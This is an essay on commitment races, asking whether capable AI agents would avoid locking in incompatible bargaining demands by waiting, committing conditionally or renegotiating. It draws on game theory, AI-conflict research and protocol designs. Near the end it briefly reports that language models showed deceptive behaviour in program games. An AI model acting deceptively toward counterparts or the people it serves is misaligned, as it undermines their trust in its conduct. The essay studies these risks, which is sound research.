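# Would capable agents avoid locking in incompatible bargaining demands? Waiting, conditional commitments and renegotiation

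## Commitment races and the reply that capable agents would avoid them

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done, though all would be better off if everyone waited. The idea comes from bargaining theory, where an agent that cannot back down often gets more than one that can. Some AI safety researchers fear that advanced AI systems will bind themselves early to demands that turn out to be incompatible, such as two claims to 60% of the same prize. The systems would then end up in a conflict that all of them had wanted to avoid.

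A natural reply is that any system capable of fighting a ruinous conflict could also foresee it. Such a system would wait before binding itself, leave itself room to make concessions, or make early commitment pointless by refusing to reward it. This reply assumes that agents dislike disaster and can think ahead, but it also needs several further assumptions, some of which come close to assuming that the agents have already solved their bargaining problem.

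### Commitment as a bargaining tactic

A commitment here is a step that binds an agent to act in a set way later, even if it would then prefer not to. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why anyone would want to bind themselves like this. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would part with it for somewhat less than $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it, so the situation alone doesn't determine the price.

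The buyer can settle the price by limiting his own freedom to pay more. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller can see the bet and has not already committed himself to $19,000 in a similar way.

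Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. The first firm offer wins there, because the other side can only take it or leave it. Next, he had the parties bargain by letter. Each offer binds its sender once signed, but the other side doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives, so both may sign before either letter arrives. If they do, there is no sale, because each is bound to a position that the other cannot accept.

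Game theorists study the same structure in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each prefers, from best to worst, driving on while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash, so he swerves and the first driver wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

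### Dividing 100 units

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a modern version of the crossed letters in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. A demand is locked in when neither the agent that made it nor its successors can change it.

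In a simple example, agents A and B divide 100 units, and each either stays flexible or locks in a demand of 60.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A locks in 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each agent ranks its possible results 60, 50, 40, 0, which is the ranking of a driver in Chicken.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and an outcome is efficient if no such change is possible. Three of the four outcomes in the table are efficient because A and B receive all 100 units between them. The double lock-in is inefficient because both agents do better in every other outcome. Both therefore have an interest in avoiding it, but they disagree about which of the other three outcomes to have instead, because A likes best the one that B likes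 least.

The remaining distinction is between judging a choice ex ante, before the agent learns what the other side has done, and ex post, after it has learned. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will lock in. If A locks in too, it expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 units. If it stays flexible, it expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. Ex ante, locking in is better. If B holds the same belief about A, B locks in as well, and ex post both get nothing. Both calculated correctly but were wrong about each other, and nothing in the situation forced their beliefs to be right.

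In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton calls conflict costly ex post if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they got. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task.) He argues that rational agents end up in such conflict mainly because they hide what they know about their own strength or resolve, cannot bind themselves to a peace they would all like, or miscoordinate. More capable agents could plausibly do much to address the first two causes, for instance by letting others inspect copies of themselves. Incompatible commitments are a form of miscoordination, and Clifton argues that being better able to disclose information and make commitments does not eliminate them, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others have committed to. A greater ability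 to commit could even make this kind of conflict more likely.

### Why agents that weigh only consequences would race

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) named the argument that AI systems might be drawn into such races, and gave its best-known statement, in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than is usual in ethics. These agents choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history, including whether their present options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour.

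Kokotajlo describes consequentialist agents as both cowards and bullies. In the 100-unit example, a consequentialist B that learns of A's lock-in accepts 40 because the alternative is 0, even though A set out to exploit it. If A is also a consequentialist, it can foresee this and has a strong reason to lock in. But B can reason about A in the same way. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of any commitment by the other, and wants the other to learn of its commitment in time to give in.

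Kokotajlo notes that in ordinary life even a consequentialist will refuse to hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if giving in would invite more bullying later. He worries about cases where the stakes are high enough, or reputation weak enough, that this incentive to refuse is too weak. He adds that repeated dealings need not help, citing the folk theorem, a family of results on repeated games. Under these results, many divisions, including very lopsided ones, can be stable as long as each player expects punishment for departing from them. Lopsided outcomes are therefore possible, but concluding that whoever commits first will get the outcome it wants requires the further claim that early commitment fixes what everyone expects.

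He also argues that the rarity of such fights among people may be poor evidence about AI. People can rarely bind themselves for life at will, but an AI might do so by altering its own code. Its commitments might also be easier to believe, and some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against.

Agents don't have to be greedy for this to happen. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

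The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both split 100 units evenly when the two agents are in the same position, but they can disagree when the agents' positions differ. Suppose A can use all 100 units and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution still gives each agent 50, because that split maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because the most A could hope for is twice the most B could hope for. If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, their claims add up to about 117. Both claims follow from respectable theories of fairness, yet each agent sees the other's claim as an attack that it has bound itself to punish.

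Kokotajlo does not claim that this is likely to happen. He says he is not certain the problem is big, but that the stakes justify more thought than it has received.

### What "first" means

Agents in a commitment race learn about each other while they make choices, each along its own timeline, and a consequentialist gives in to the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Kokotajlo therefore warns against literally picturing it as a race against the clock that a fast enough agent could win outright.

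Suppose A locks in 60 on Monday, and B locks in 60 on Tuesday before learning of A's commitment. A was first, but B did not know there was a commitment to give in to, so both get 0. Now suppose A has not committed, and B is going to lock in 60 on Tuesday whatever happens. A can work this out on Monday by reading B's code, and a consequentialist A will then settle for 40. B wins because of a commitment it has not yet made. In both cases the result depends on what each agent knew when it chose.

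Schelling had already seen that ignorance can be an advantage here. If a party cannot receive messages, news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it. If the other side knows this, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

Studying a counterpart before acting can therefore hurt an agent, even though learning more is normally wise, because the agent may discover a commitment that it then has reason to obey. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where the parties exchange no messages and only predict or simulate each other. Such an agent may want to become "updateless", that is, to follow the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows. Kokotajlo likens this step to making many commitments at once. The agent would take it with whatever understanding of bargaining it had at the time.

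### Three versions of the reply

Kokotajlo raised the reply himself, imagining an objector who says "surely they wouldn't be so stupid as to make those commitments". He answers that the agents will weigh the advantage of committing early against the advantage of learning and thinking more, but that the first consideration pulls each agent towards committing sooner than would be best for all of them together. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either may end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do worse if the game ends early. Defenders of the reply have to explain why capable agents would escape this pull, and they have offered three kinds of explanation.

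One reply is that capable agents would wait. A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), makes a version of this argument. It argues that there is no real time pressure. The main deadline is when an agent reads the other side's commitment, and until then it can think for as long as it likes about what to demand. According to the post, superintelligent agents would use this time well, and their demands would match closely. Waiting here means delaying both the commitment and any look at the other side.

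The post's author lost confidence in this within days. One difficulty was that an agent might find it hard to think about what to demand without picturing its counterpart accurately enough to be swayed by it. A second difficulty seemed possibly fatal. An agent that has resolved never to yield could apparently gain by making one exception and yielding to counterparts that committed before they could have known of the exception. The exception cannot have caused those commitments, so adding it does not seem to attract more of them, and it saves the agent from some disasters. But if sensible agents add it, committing in ignorance becomes advantageous, and the race starts again.

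Another explanation is that capable agents would make commitments that can give way or be renegotiated. The same post describes a simple way to limit the damage when commitments conflict. Two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends with a share x, then x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), which gives x = 47, so each side loses only a little when the overlap is small. Applied to two locked-in demands of 60, the same rule gives x = 40 − 0.5 × (60 − x), so each agent keeps 20 units instead of the zero it received in the original example.

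Making collisions less harmful can also make agents more willing to risk them. Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that B will lock in. Staying flexible is then worth 47.5 units to A, while locking in is worth 45 under the original payoffs, so A stays flexible. If a collision instead leaves A with 20 units, locking in is worth 50, so A locks in. Limiting the damage has made a collision more likely, and whether agents are better off overall depends on how much more likely.

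DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) propose a more elaborate design in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A "renegotiation program" contains a default way of playing. If both players submit such programs, and both programs pick the same Pareto improvement on the default outcome, they play that improvement. Otherwise they keep to the defaults. Two agents with default demands of 60 could thus end with 50 each if both programs name an even split, but if each program names 55–45 in its own favour, both agents still get 0. Agreement can also fail earlier, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) observe in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that even players who can make credible joint commitments may be unable to settle on a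 particular outcome because they disagree about what would happen by default.

The last explanation is that capable agents would refuse to reward early commitment. If A knows that B will not accept 40 from an agent that bound itself in order to take 60, A has nothing to gain by binding itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, has proposed a milder policy in which B accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that A gains nothing by making them. But B must be ready to turn down 40 units and take 0 when the offer comes, which a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would not do. A policy of refusal is therefore itself a commitment, and it has to include a view of what counts as unfair. The two AGIs that go to war over rival ideas of fairness both follow such policies.

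### Five premises

All three versions start from the thought that capable agents foresee the danger. To get from there to the conclusion that they avoid incompatible lock-in, the reply in its full form needs five premises:

1. The agents foresee the danger of incompatible commitments.
2. Less rigid courses are available to them, such as waiting or making commitments that are conditional, revocable or open to renegotiation.
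3. Each agent prefers such a course to a rigid commitment.
4. Each agent expects the others to choose likewise.
5. All of this holds before anyone makes the first irreversible commitment.

The version based on refusal needs less flexibility than premise 2 assumes, but it needs a stronger premise 4, because the agents must also expect one another to have compatible views about which demands are fair.

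General capability supports premise 1 most directly. But foresight alone doesn't show that agents would avoid incompatible demands, since both drivers in a game of Chicken know they may crash. Premise 2 is partly an engineering question about whether agents can build flexible commitments that others can verify.

At premise 3, the interests of one agent can differ from those of all the agents together. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an obvious fix to its own example, which is to have each AI demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. It points out that each AI may fear that the other will exploit this willingness to back down by making a high demand, and may therefore keep its commitment unconditional. The group draws the same contrast for safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that make all of them at least as well off whatever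 their original strategies were. Such a change is better for everyone ex post, but when each agent would choose it ex ante is a separate question.

Premise 4 can conflict with premise 3. In the 100-unit example, an agent that is sure the other will stay flexible gets 50 by staying flexible too and 60 by locking in, so its confidence gives it a reason to lock in. The two premises are compatible only if the less rigid option protects the agent that chooses it, so that a counterpart gains nothing by being rigid in response. An agent that believes its counterpart has this protection has less reason to race, but it has to form that belief before it can check whether it is true.

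Premise 5 concerns timing, and an agent can satisfy the other four premises and still come too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of the reply about safe Pareto improvements and thinks advanced AIs will probably use them by default. It does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AI systems or the people directing them might hastily make crude commitments that rule such improvements out. Premise 5 depends on the agents that make the first binding choices, and Clifton suggests that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can reflect on their own reasoning well enough to anticipate such conflicts.

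## When waiting is better than committing, and whether agents can agree to wait

The simplest version of the reply is that capable agents would wait rather than commit. This assumes that the agents foresee the danger (premise 1) and that each prefers waiting to binding itself (premise 3). Game theorists usually assume premise 1, because the players in their models know every possible outcome and its value to each side. Whether such players wait depends on how likely each thinks the other is to commit and how much each would lose by giving in.

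### The threshold for committing

Suppose again that agents A and B divide 100 units, but let the locked-in demand be any number d between 50 and 100. A thinks that B will lock in this demand with probability p. If A locks in too, it gets d when B stays flexible and nothing when B does not, so it expects (1 − p) × d. If A stays flexible, it expects (1 − p) × 50 + p × (100 − d). Locking in is better whenever

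p < (d − 50) / 50.

For a demand of 60 the threshold is 20%, so A preferred to lock in when it thought B had a 10% chance of locking in, and to stay flexible when it thought the chance was 25%. For a demand of 90 the threshold is 80%. Larger demands are tempting partly because they yield more when they succeed, and partly because giving in to one leaves a side with so little that it loses hardly anything by risking a clash.

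If each agent commits with the threshold probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour (a mixed-strategy equilibrium). Their commitments then clash with a probability equal to the threshold squared.

| Demand | Each commits with probability | Both commit and clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 units |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 units |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 units |
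| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 units |

Two agents that always waited would get 50 each.

These figures are not a forecast, because the game has two other equilibria, in which one agent commits, the other gives way, and no clash occurs. But A and B can reach one of those only if they have some means of knowing which of them should give way. If they are alike and reason alike, the mixed equilibrium is the only one in which they both use the same strategy.

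The advantage of committing over waiting is (d − 50) − 50p, so the surer A is that B will wait, the more A gains by committing. If B announces that it intends to wait and A believes it, the announcement only strengthens A's incentive to commit. A shared intention to wait is therefore not self-enforcing, even if both agents are sincere and understand how much they would lose in a clash.

Not every coordination problem has this structure. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers half a stag to a hare. A hunter who is sure that the other will go for the stag therefore wants to do the same. In the 100-unit example, by contrast, an agent that is sure the other will wait has a reason to commit.

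### Cheap commitments that may fail

The table assumes that the demand is fixed and that every attempt to commit works. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), the two sides choose their own demands. They decide at the same time whether to try to commit, which slightly lowers a player's payoff, and an uncommitted player accepts whatever a committed one leaves. If attempts never fail, every equilibrium without randomization gives the whole surplus to one side. The players cannot reach an efficient compromise, even though nothing in the model prevents side payments.

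The 2008 version of their model also covers attempts to commit that may fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q < 1, only one outcome remains after repeatedly eliminating choices that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does. In that outcome, conflict occurs with probability q².

To see why, suppose that in the 100-unit example attempts succeed 90% of the time and B tries to claim all 100 units. If A holds back, it gets 50 units when B's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, so it expects 5 units. If A also tries to claim everything, it still gets nothing unless B fails, but then it gets 100 units if its own attempt succeeds and 50 if it doesn't, so it expects 9.5 units. A should therefore try too, as long as trying costs less than 4.5 units. B can reason the same way, so they clash 81% of the time and each expects 9.5 units minus the cost of trying, compared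 with 50 if both had held back.

B cannot make it worthwhile for A to hold back by asking for a little less. A would do better by holding back if B's demand left it 6 units, but the two choose at the same time, so a B that expected A to hold back would claim those 6 units too. Waiting therefore cannot be sustained in this model, even though both players understand it perfectly. The small chance that a commitment fails makes waiting harder to sustain. If B's commitment were certain to succeed, A would only waste the cost of its own attempt, so it would hold back. Even then, there is a third outcome in which both sides randomize. With a cost of 1 unit in the 100-unit example, each would commit 98% of the time, and they would clash 96% of the time.

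In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) say this result requires commitments to be irreversible, carry only a small cost, be uncertain to succeed, and be possible only before negotiations start. They then change one of these conditions by letting every commitment lapse at the end of a bargaining round. The players take turns proposing, and before each proposal both can visibly commit to rejecting anything below some share, at a small cost that rises with the share.

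Agreement is now immediate. The player about to propose gains nothing by committing, since it can offer what the other will accept. The responder commits to the largest share that leaves the proposer as well off as if it waited for the next round. If each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 10%, then with very many rounds and negligible costs, the proposer gets about 47 of 100 units and the responder about 53. The players avoid a clash because only the responder commits, but this requires a fixed order of proposals that both know in advance.

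Commitments that lapse at uncertain times do not help as much. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model in *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random. Negotiators start by committing to incompatible offers and agree only once one of the commitments has lapsed. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms are.

Larger groups have another way to avoid the losses from incompatible demands if they don't need everyone's consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies several players who can each declare, before a vote, that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold. Under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, plausibly because the others can leave anyone who demands too much out of the deal. Under unanimity an inefficient equilibrium always exists. This is the rule that applies to two agents who need each other's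 consent.

### Choosing when to move

An agent that waits has a clear advantage because it can see what the other has done. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) model this with two competing firms that each choose how much to produce. A firm may fix its quantity in period 1, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or wait until period 2 and see what the rival did in period 1. If only one firm commits in period 1, it becomes the leader and its rival has to adapt.

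The game has three equilibria in which the firms do not randomize. In two of them, one firm commits early and the other, expecting this, waits. In the third, both move early and produce the amounts they would have if they had chosen at the same time. Both firms waiting is not an equilibrium, because either could then profit by moving early.

A and B could imitate the equilibrium in which both firms move early by each locking in 50. But if neither sees the other's commitment before making its own, locking in 50 is never better for A than staying flexible, and is sometimes much worse. If B is flexible or has also locked in 50, A gets 50 with either choice. If B has locked in 60, A gets nothing by locking in 50 and 40 by staying flexible. A modest commitment can beat waiting only if the other side learns of it in time to be deterred. Hamilton and Slutsky's firms face the same comparison, so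 only the equilibria with a leader and a follower avoid choices that waiting would match or beat in every case.

Hamilton and Slutsky also studied a version in which the firms first make binding announcements of when they will produce. In theory, both choose the early period, but in an experiment on this version, reported in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, a substantial proportion of subjects chose to wait. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) tested the version in which firms commit directly to quantities. Outcomes with a leader and a follower were extremely rare, and the firms often produced the same quantities as in ordinary simultaneous competition.

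People also seem to hold back somewhat in bargaining. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), subjects could commit to rejecting low offers before the other side made its proposal. They exploited this power, but less than theory predicts.

These results are evidence against assuming that anyone who can commit early will commit as fully as they can. They are weaker evidence that capable agents would hold back, because the subjects departed from what theory recommends to a player who cares only about the payoffs. An agent better at pursuing those payoffs might depart from it less.

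### Ruling out some actions instead of fixing one

An agent can commit partially, by ruling out some actions and keeping the rest open. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops, for example, rules out retreat but can still decide how they will fight. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) analysed a game in which two players simultaneously restrict their own range of actions, then choose from what is left. The restrictions are perfectly binding. Each action is a number in an interval, and payoffs change smoothly. Each player always has a single best reply to the other's action, and its payoff falls as it moves away from that reply in either direction.

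Partial commitment greatly increases the number of possible outcomes. All equilibria of the original game remain possible, since each player can commit to its equilibrium action and the other then has no reason to do anything else. The players can also reach leader-follower outcomes if the leader fixes one action and the follower restricts nothing. Bade and colleagues prove that any outcome the players can reach through some pair of restrictions can also be reached through a simple pair, in which one player fixes a single action and the other rules out every action on one side of its best reply.

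So one side can stay flexible while the other commits completely. Flexibility can also benefit both sides, and Bade and colleagues suggest that countries competing for investment could use such restrictions to moderate a race to lower taxes. But the outcomes are generically inefficient, meaning that players can reach an efficient one only if the payoffs happen to allow it. Committing gradually over several rounds does not change which outcomes are possible.

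These results do not apply directly to the 100-unit example, where payoffs drop suddenly to zero when demands become incompatible. The same idea can be tried there, but partial commitments leave room for mistakes only if agents don't try to claim that room for themselves. Suppose each agent locks in only a minimum share, and they split evenly unless a minimum prevents it. If B has ruled out accepting less than 45, A does best by ruling out anything below 55, so that the two minimums use up the whole prize. If A instead guesses that B's minimum is 40 and sets its own at 60, the minimums add up to 105 and the agents clash, even though B had left more than half the prize open.

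### Waiting to learn whether the other side will compromise

Waiting does better when an agent is unsure whether the other side would ever give in. In Yao (2024), *Brook no compromise*, two political factions both dislike the status quo but prefer different reforms, and either reform needs both factions' consent. A "soft" faction would accept its opponent's reform rather than keep the status quo, and a "hard" one would not. Neither faction knows which kind the other is. Opportunities to commit arrive at random times, and once a faction commits to its reform, the other must immediately accept that reform or leave the status quo in place for good.

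Hard factions commit as soon as they can. Soft factions at first pass up opportunities to commit, because committing against a hard opponent would cause a deadlock that they could have avoided by accepting its reform. As time passes without a commitment, each soft faction becomes more confident that its opponent is also soft, since a hard one would probably have committed by then. Eventually it fears being beaten to a commitment more than it fears causing a deadlock, and from then on it commits at its first opportunity.

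Suppose A and B are in this position, with 60 units for the side whose demand prevails, 40 for the side that gives in, and nothing for either if they deadlock. Opportunities come equally often to both kinds of agent, and nothing else reveals which kind an agent is. A soft A then switches when it puts the chance that B is hard at one third. If A commits at that moment, it gets 60 with probability two thirds, so it expects 40. If it lets the opportunity pass, it expects 50 against a soft B, which is as likely as A to get the next one. Against a hard B it expects 20, because it gets 40 only if B acts before A does, and the chance of that is even. Weighting 50 by two thirds and 20 by one third also gives 40, so A is indifferent.

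The more likely A initially thinks it is that B is hard, the longer A waits. If opportunities come once a month on average, A waits about three weeks when it starts with a 50% belief that B is hard, and about two months when it starts at 80%. Without any delay, half of all meetings between a soft and a hard agent would end in avoidable deadlock. Waiting three weeks reduces this to a quarter, and waiting two months reduces it to about 6%.

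But soft agents do not wait if they care enough about winning. With demands of 90 instead of 60, A would wait only if it were at least 89% sure that B was hard. Soft agents also do not wait if they already think their opponent is probably soft, as in the threshold calculation. This counts against the view that capable agents would wait because they know one another to be sensible.

Yao also considers leaks that expose a faction as soft. Its opponent, whether hard or soft, then has no reason to hold back. The exposed faction waits longer because it can no longer infer much from its opponent's not having committed yet. Even the prospect of leaks makes soft factions more patient, so they deadlock less often and are better off on average. However, a faction that is actually exposed becomes less likely to get its way.

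Yao's model assumes that the other side sees every commitment immediately and replies before making one of its own, so two soft factions never deadlock. In a commitment race, the danger is that both sides commit before either has seen the other's commitment. Waiting survives in the model partly because this cannot happen.

### Giving up the power to commit

If both agents benefit from waiting but each is tempted to exploit the other's waiting, they might agree to make commitment impossible for a time. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, study players with a similar option. Over several periods, each player may rule out some of its actions for a small payoff penalty, do nothing for now, or "commit to not commit", which permanently gives up its power to rule out actions. Committing to not commit carries no penalty and is fully credible.

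Dutta and Ishii find that in stag hunts and in pure coordination games, where both players rank all outcomes in the same order, the only equilibrium outcome is the one both like best, provided players do not randomize over their commitments. This result requires the option to renounce commitment. Without it, each player may rule out its part of the best outcome for fear that staying flexible would lead to something worse. Once a player has renounced commitment, it no longer has to worry about what it would do next, and the other player can safely aim for the outcome both prefer.

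The result does not extend to games in general. Dutta and Ishii give an example in which the only equilibrium of the original game pays each player 8, but when the players can commit, both may first rule out the action that leads there and end up with 6 each. In the 100-unit example, the agents also want different outcomes. If B alone gives up its power to commit, A can lock in 60 without risking a clash, because B has become predictable.

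A and B therefore have to renounce commitment together, or each has to make its promise depend on the other's. An outside body could also punish anyone who breaks a pact to wait. Suppose B keeps the pact and the body has a 25% chance of detecting a breach by A. A gains 10 units by locking in 60, so the penalty has to exceed 40 units to deter A. A pact is harder to enforce when agents have more to gain from breaking it. If A could lock in 90, it would gain 40, and the penalty would have to exceed 160 units, which is more than the whole prize.

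### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol lets agents commit whenever they like, but makes every commitment tentative for a fixed period. The name refers to a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back and the driver has one last chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a powerful international body or Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. This system has to establish when each agent published its commitment. Committing there also has to be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing anywhere else. The basic protocol has three rules:

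1. A commitment becomes binding only when a fixed time has passed since its publication. Nobody can shorten this period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

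The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code that fixes the decision without revealing it. The agent adds random text to the decision before computing the code, so others can't discover the decision by trying every possible one.

Suppose the tentative period is one hour. A publishes a demand for 60 units at 12:00, and B, which has not yet seen it, also demands 60 units for itself at 12:01. Ordinarily both would be locked in and get nothing. Under the protocol, A has until 13:00 to reconsider and B has until 13:01, and both know that A published first.

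B has three main options. If it keeps its demand whatever happens, it gets 60 if A withdraws and nothing if A does not. If it withdraws whatever happens, it gets 50 if A also withdraws and 40 if A does not. It can also seal the decision "withdraw only if A keeps its demand", which gives it 60 if A withdraws and 40 if A does not. This is at least as good as either alternative in both cases. A cannot make the same kind of decision, because its commitment becomes binding first. A expects B to choose the conditional option, so it keeps its demand. B then withdraws, so they avoid a clash, and A gets 60 and B gets 40.

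The secrecy rule prevents a new race within that hour. If B could prove to A at 12:30 that it would keep its demand regardless, A would do better to withdraw, so each agent would hurry to give the other such proof. The timing of a sealed decision could also reveal something, since an agent that submits one immediately has probably decided not to withdraw. To prevent this, the protocol can refuse any sealed decision that arrives too early.

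An optional fourth rule addresses bargains that the agents made too hastily. In an example based on Chicken, Alice commits first to driving on, which is worth 10 to her. Bob will have to swerve into a shrubbery and ruin his paintwork, a loss of 20. He then notices that they could both stop, and he could declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1. But Alice would have to give up her place as first, and under rule 3 she can't make this depend on Bob's later promise. The fourth rule lets Bob permit her to do so, and lets her refuse that permission. She may refuse in order to hold out for a better offer, so the two can end up bargaining right up to the deadline. Late offers would have to be limited to keep that from going wrong.

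Even without the fourth rule, the tentative period gives agents time to discover conflicts that were not obvious when they published. This matters more when there are many parties or when their commitments have complicated consequences.

Under the protocol, agents still race, but now to publish first, and the race is less destructive. If A and B are equally fast, each is first half the time and expects 50 units, whatever the size of the demand. In the mixed equilibrium, each expected 48 units with demands of 60 and only 18 with demands of 90. Agents that do not yet know who will be faster therefore have a good reason to adopt the protocol.

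Once they do know, their interests diverge. The faster agent also has less reason to be moderate because there is no longer a risk of a clash, and it could demand 99 units from a counterpart that would rather have 1 than nothing. The slower agent might then prefer to stay out of the protocol. An agent that has already found a way to commit more ruthlessly than others would also have reasons to oppose it.

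### Binding oneself outside the protocol

Within the protocol, A does not need to make an irrevocable commitment instead of a tentative one. Its demand becomes binding before B's, and B can do nothing under the rules to pressure A before then.

But B can act outside the rules. Suppose that at 12:30 B alters its own code so that it will never accept less than 60, and proves this to A. A can still withdraw until 13:00, and will get 40 units if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If A weighs only consequences, it withdraws, and B gets 60 despite having come second. B can therefore use the hour meant for correcting mistakes to put pressure on A. If A foresees this, it has a reason to bind itself outside the protocol at 12:00, which would restart the race the protocol was supposed to replace.

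For this reason the protocol has to be much more attractive than other ways of committing. That could happen if everyone uses it because everyone else does, or if its members penalize commitments made elsewhere. But penalizing is a burden, and each member would prefer the others to do it. Some commitments are also easier to penalize than others, because a contract that executes automatically on a public ledger leaves a clear record, whereas members may disagree about whether an agent that stakes its reputation has committed at all.

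An agent could also cheat while seeming to comply. It might publicly state its decision and then pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it. Others would have good reason to believe the statement, but nobody could cancel the commitment by proving that they knew the sealed decision early. Or an agent that came second might keep its demand despite the clash, so that others would give way to it in future. Making everyone anonymous would remove this motive, but it would also prevent agents from building a reputation for keeping agreements. Giving a new identity only to agents that behaved ruthlessly would fail, because others would learn to treat a new identity as a sign of ruthlessness.

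These problems make it important to know whether an agent has already bound itself. An agent can prove that it has made a commitment by showing the altered code or the signed contract. To prove that it has made none, it has to rule out every place where one could exist, including its successors, its copies, and third parties that will act on its behalf. A commitment has to become known before it can influence anyone, but an early one can still be useful if it is kept secret at first. B could bind itself on Sunday, join a pact to wait on Monday, and reveal the commitment on Tuesday.

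An inspector with access to B's code on Monday might find the commitment if it were in the code. If B had instead instructed an outside agent, the inspector would have to know about that agent and be able to examine it too. Both sides would need to trust the inspector and let it in before either had a reason to hide anything. Dutta and Ishii assume that the players' renunciation is credible, so this difficulty doesn't arise in their model.

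The pact could instead declare all earlier commitments void, which would work if the members could undo them. But if B's commitment is irreversible, declaring it void won't change what B does on Tuesday. A can then accept 40 units, which rewards B for binding itself, or refuse and get nothing.

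## Commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to

A pact to wait does not help against a commitment that someone has already made. Agents could instead commit immediately, but make their commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. This conditional commitment is one of the less rigid options that premise 2 requires. It would solve the problem if it let an agent settle with reasonable counterparts without making it vulnerable to rigid ones.

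### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitments work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 2 if both open their space and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both then keep their space closed and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

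Tennenholtz turns this into a program game, in which the players submit programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects (refuses to cooperate). If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and choose their programs at the same time.

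Cooperation that depends on matching source code is fragile, since an extra space in one program would make both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that can cooperate without having the same source code, by relying on what they can prove about each other. These designs help cooperative programs recognise one another, but they don't ensure that agents will submit cooperative programs. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models showed both cooperative and deceptive behaviour in experiments where they played games with readable programs.

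### What the commitment folk theorem leaves open

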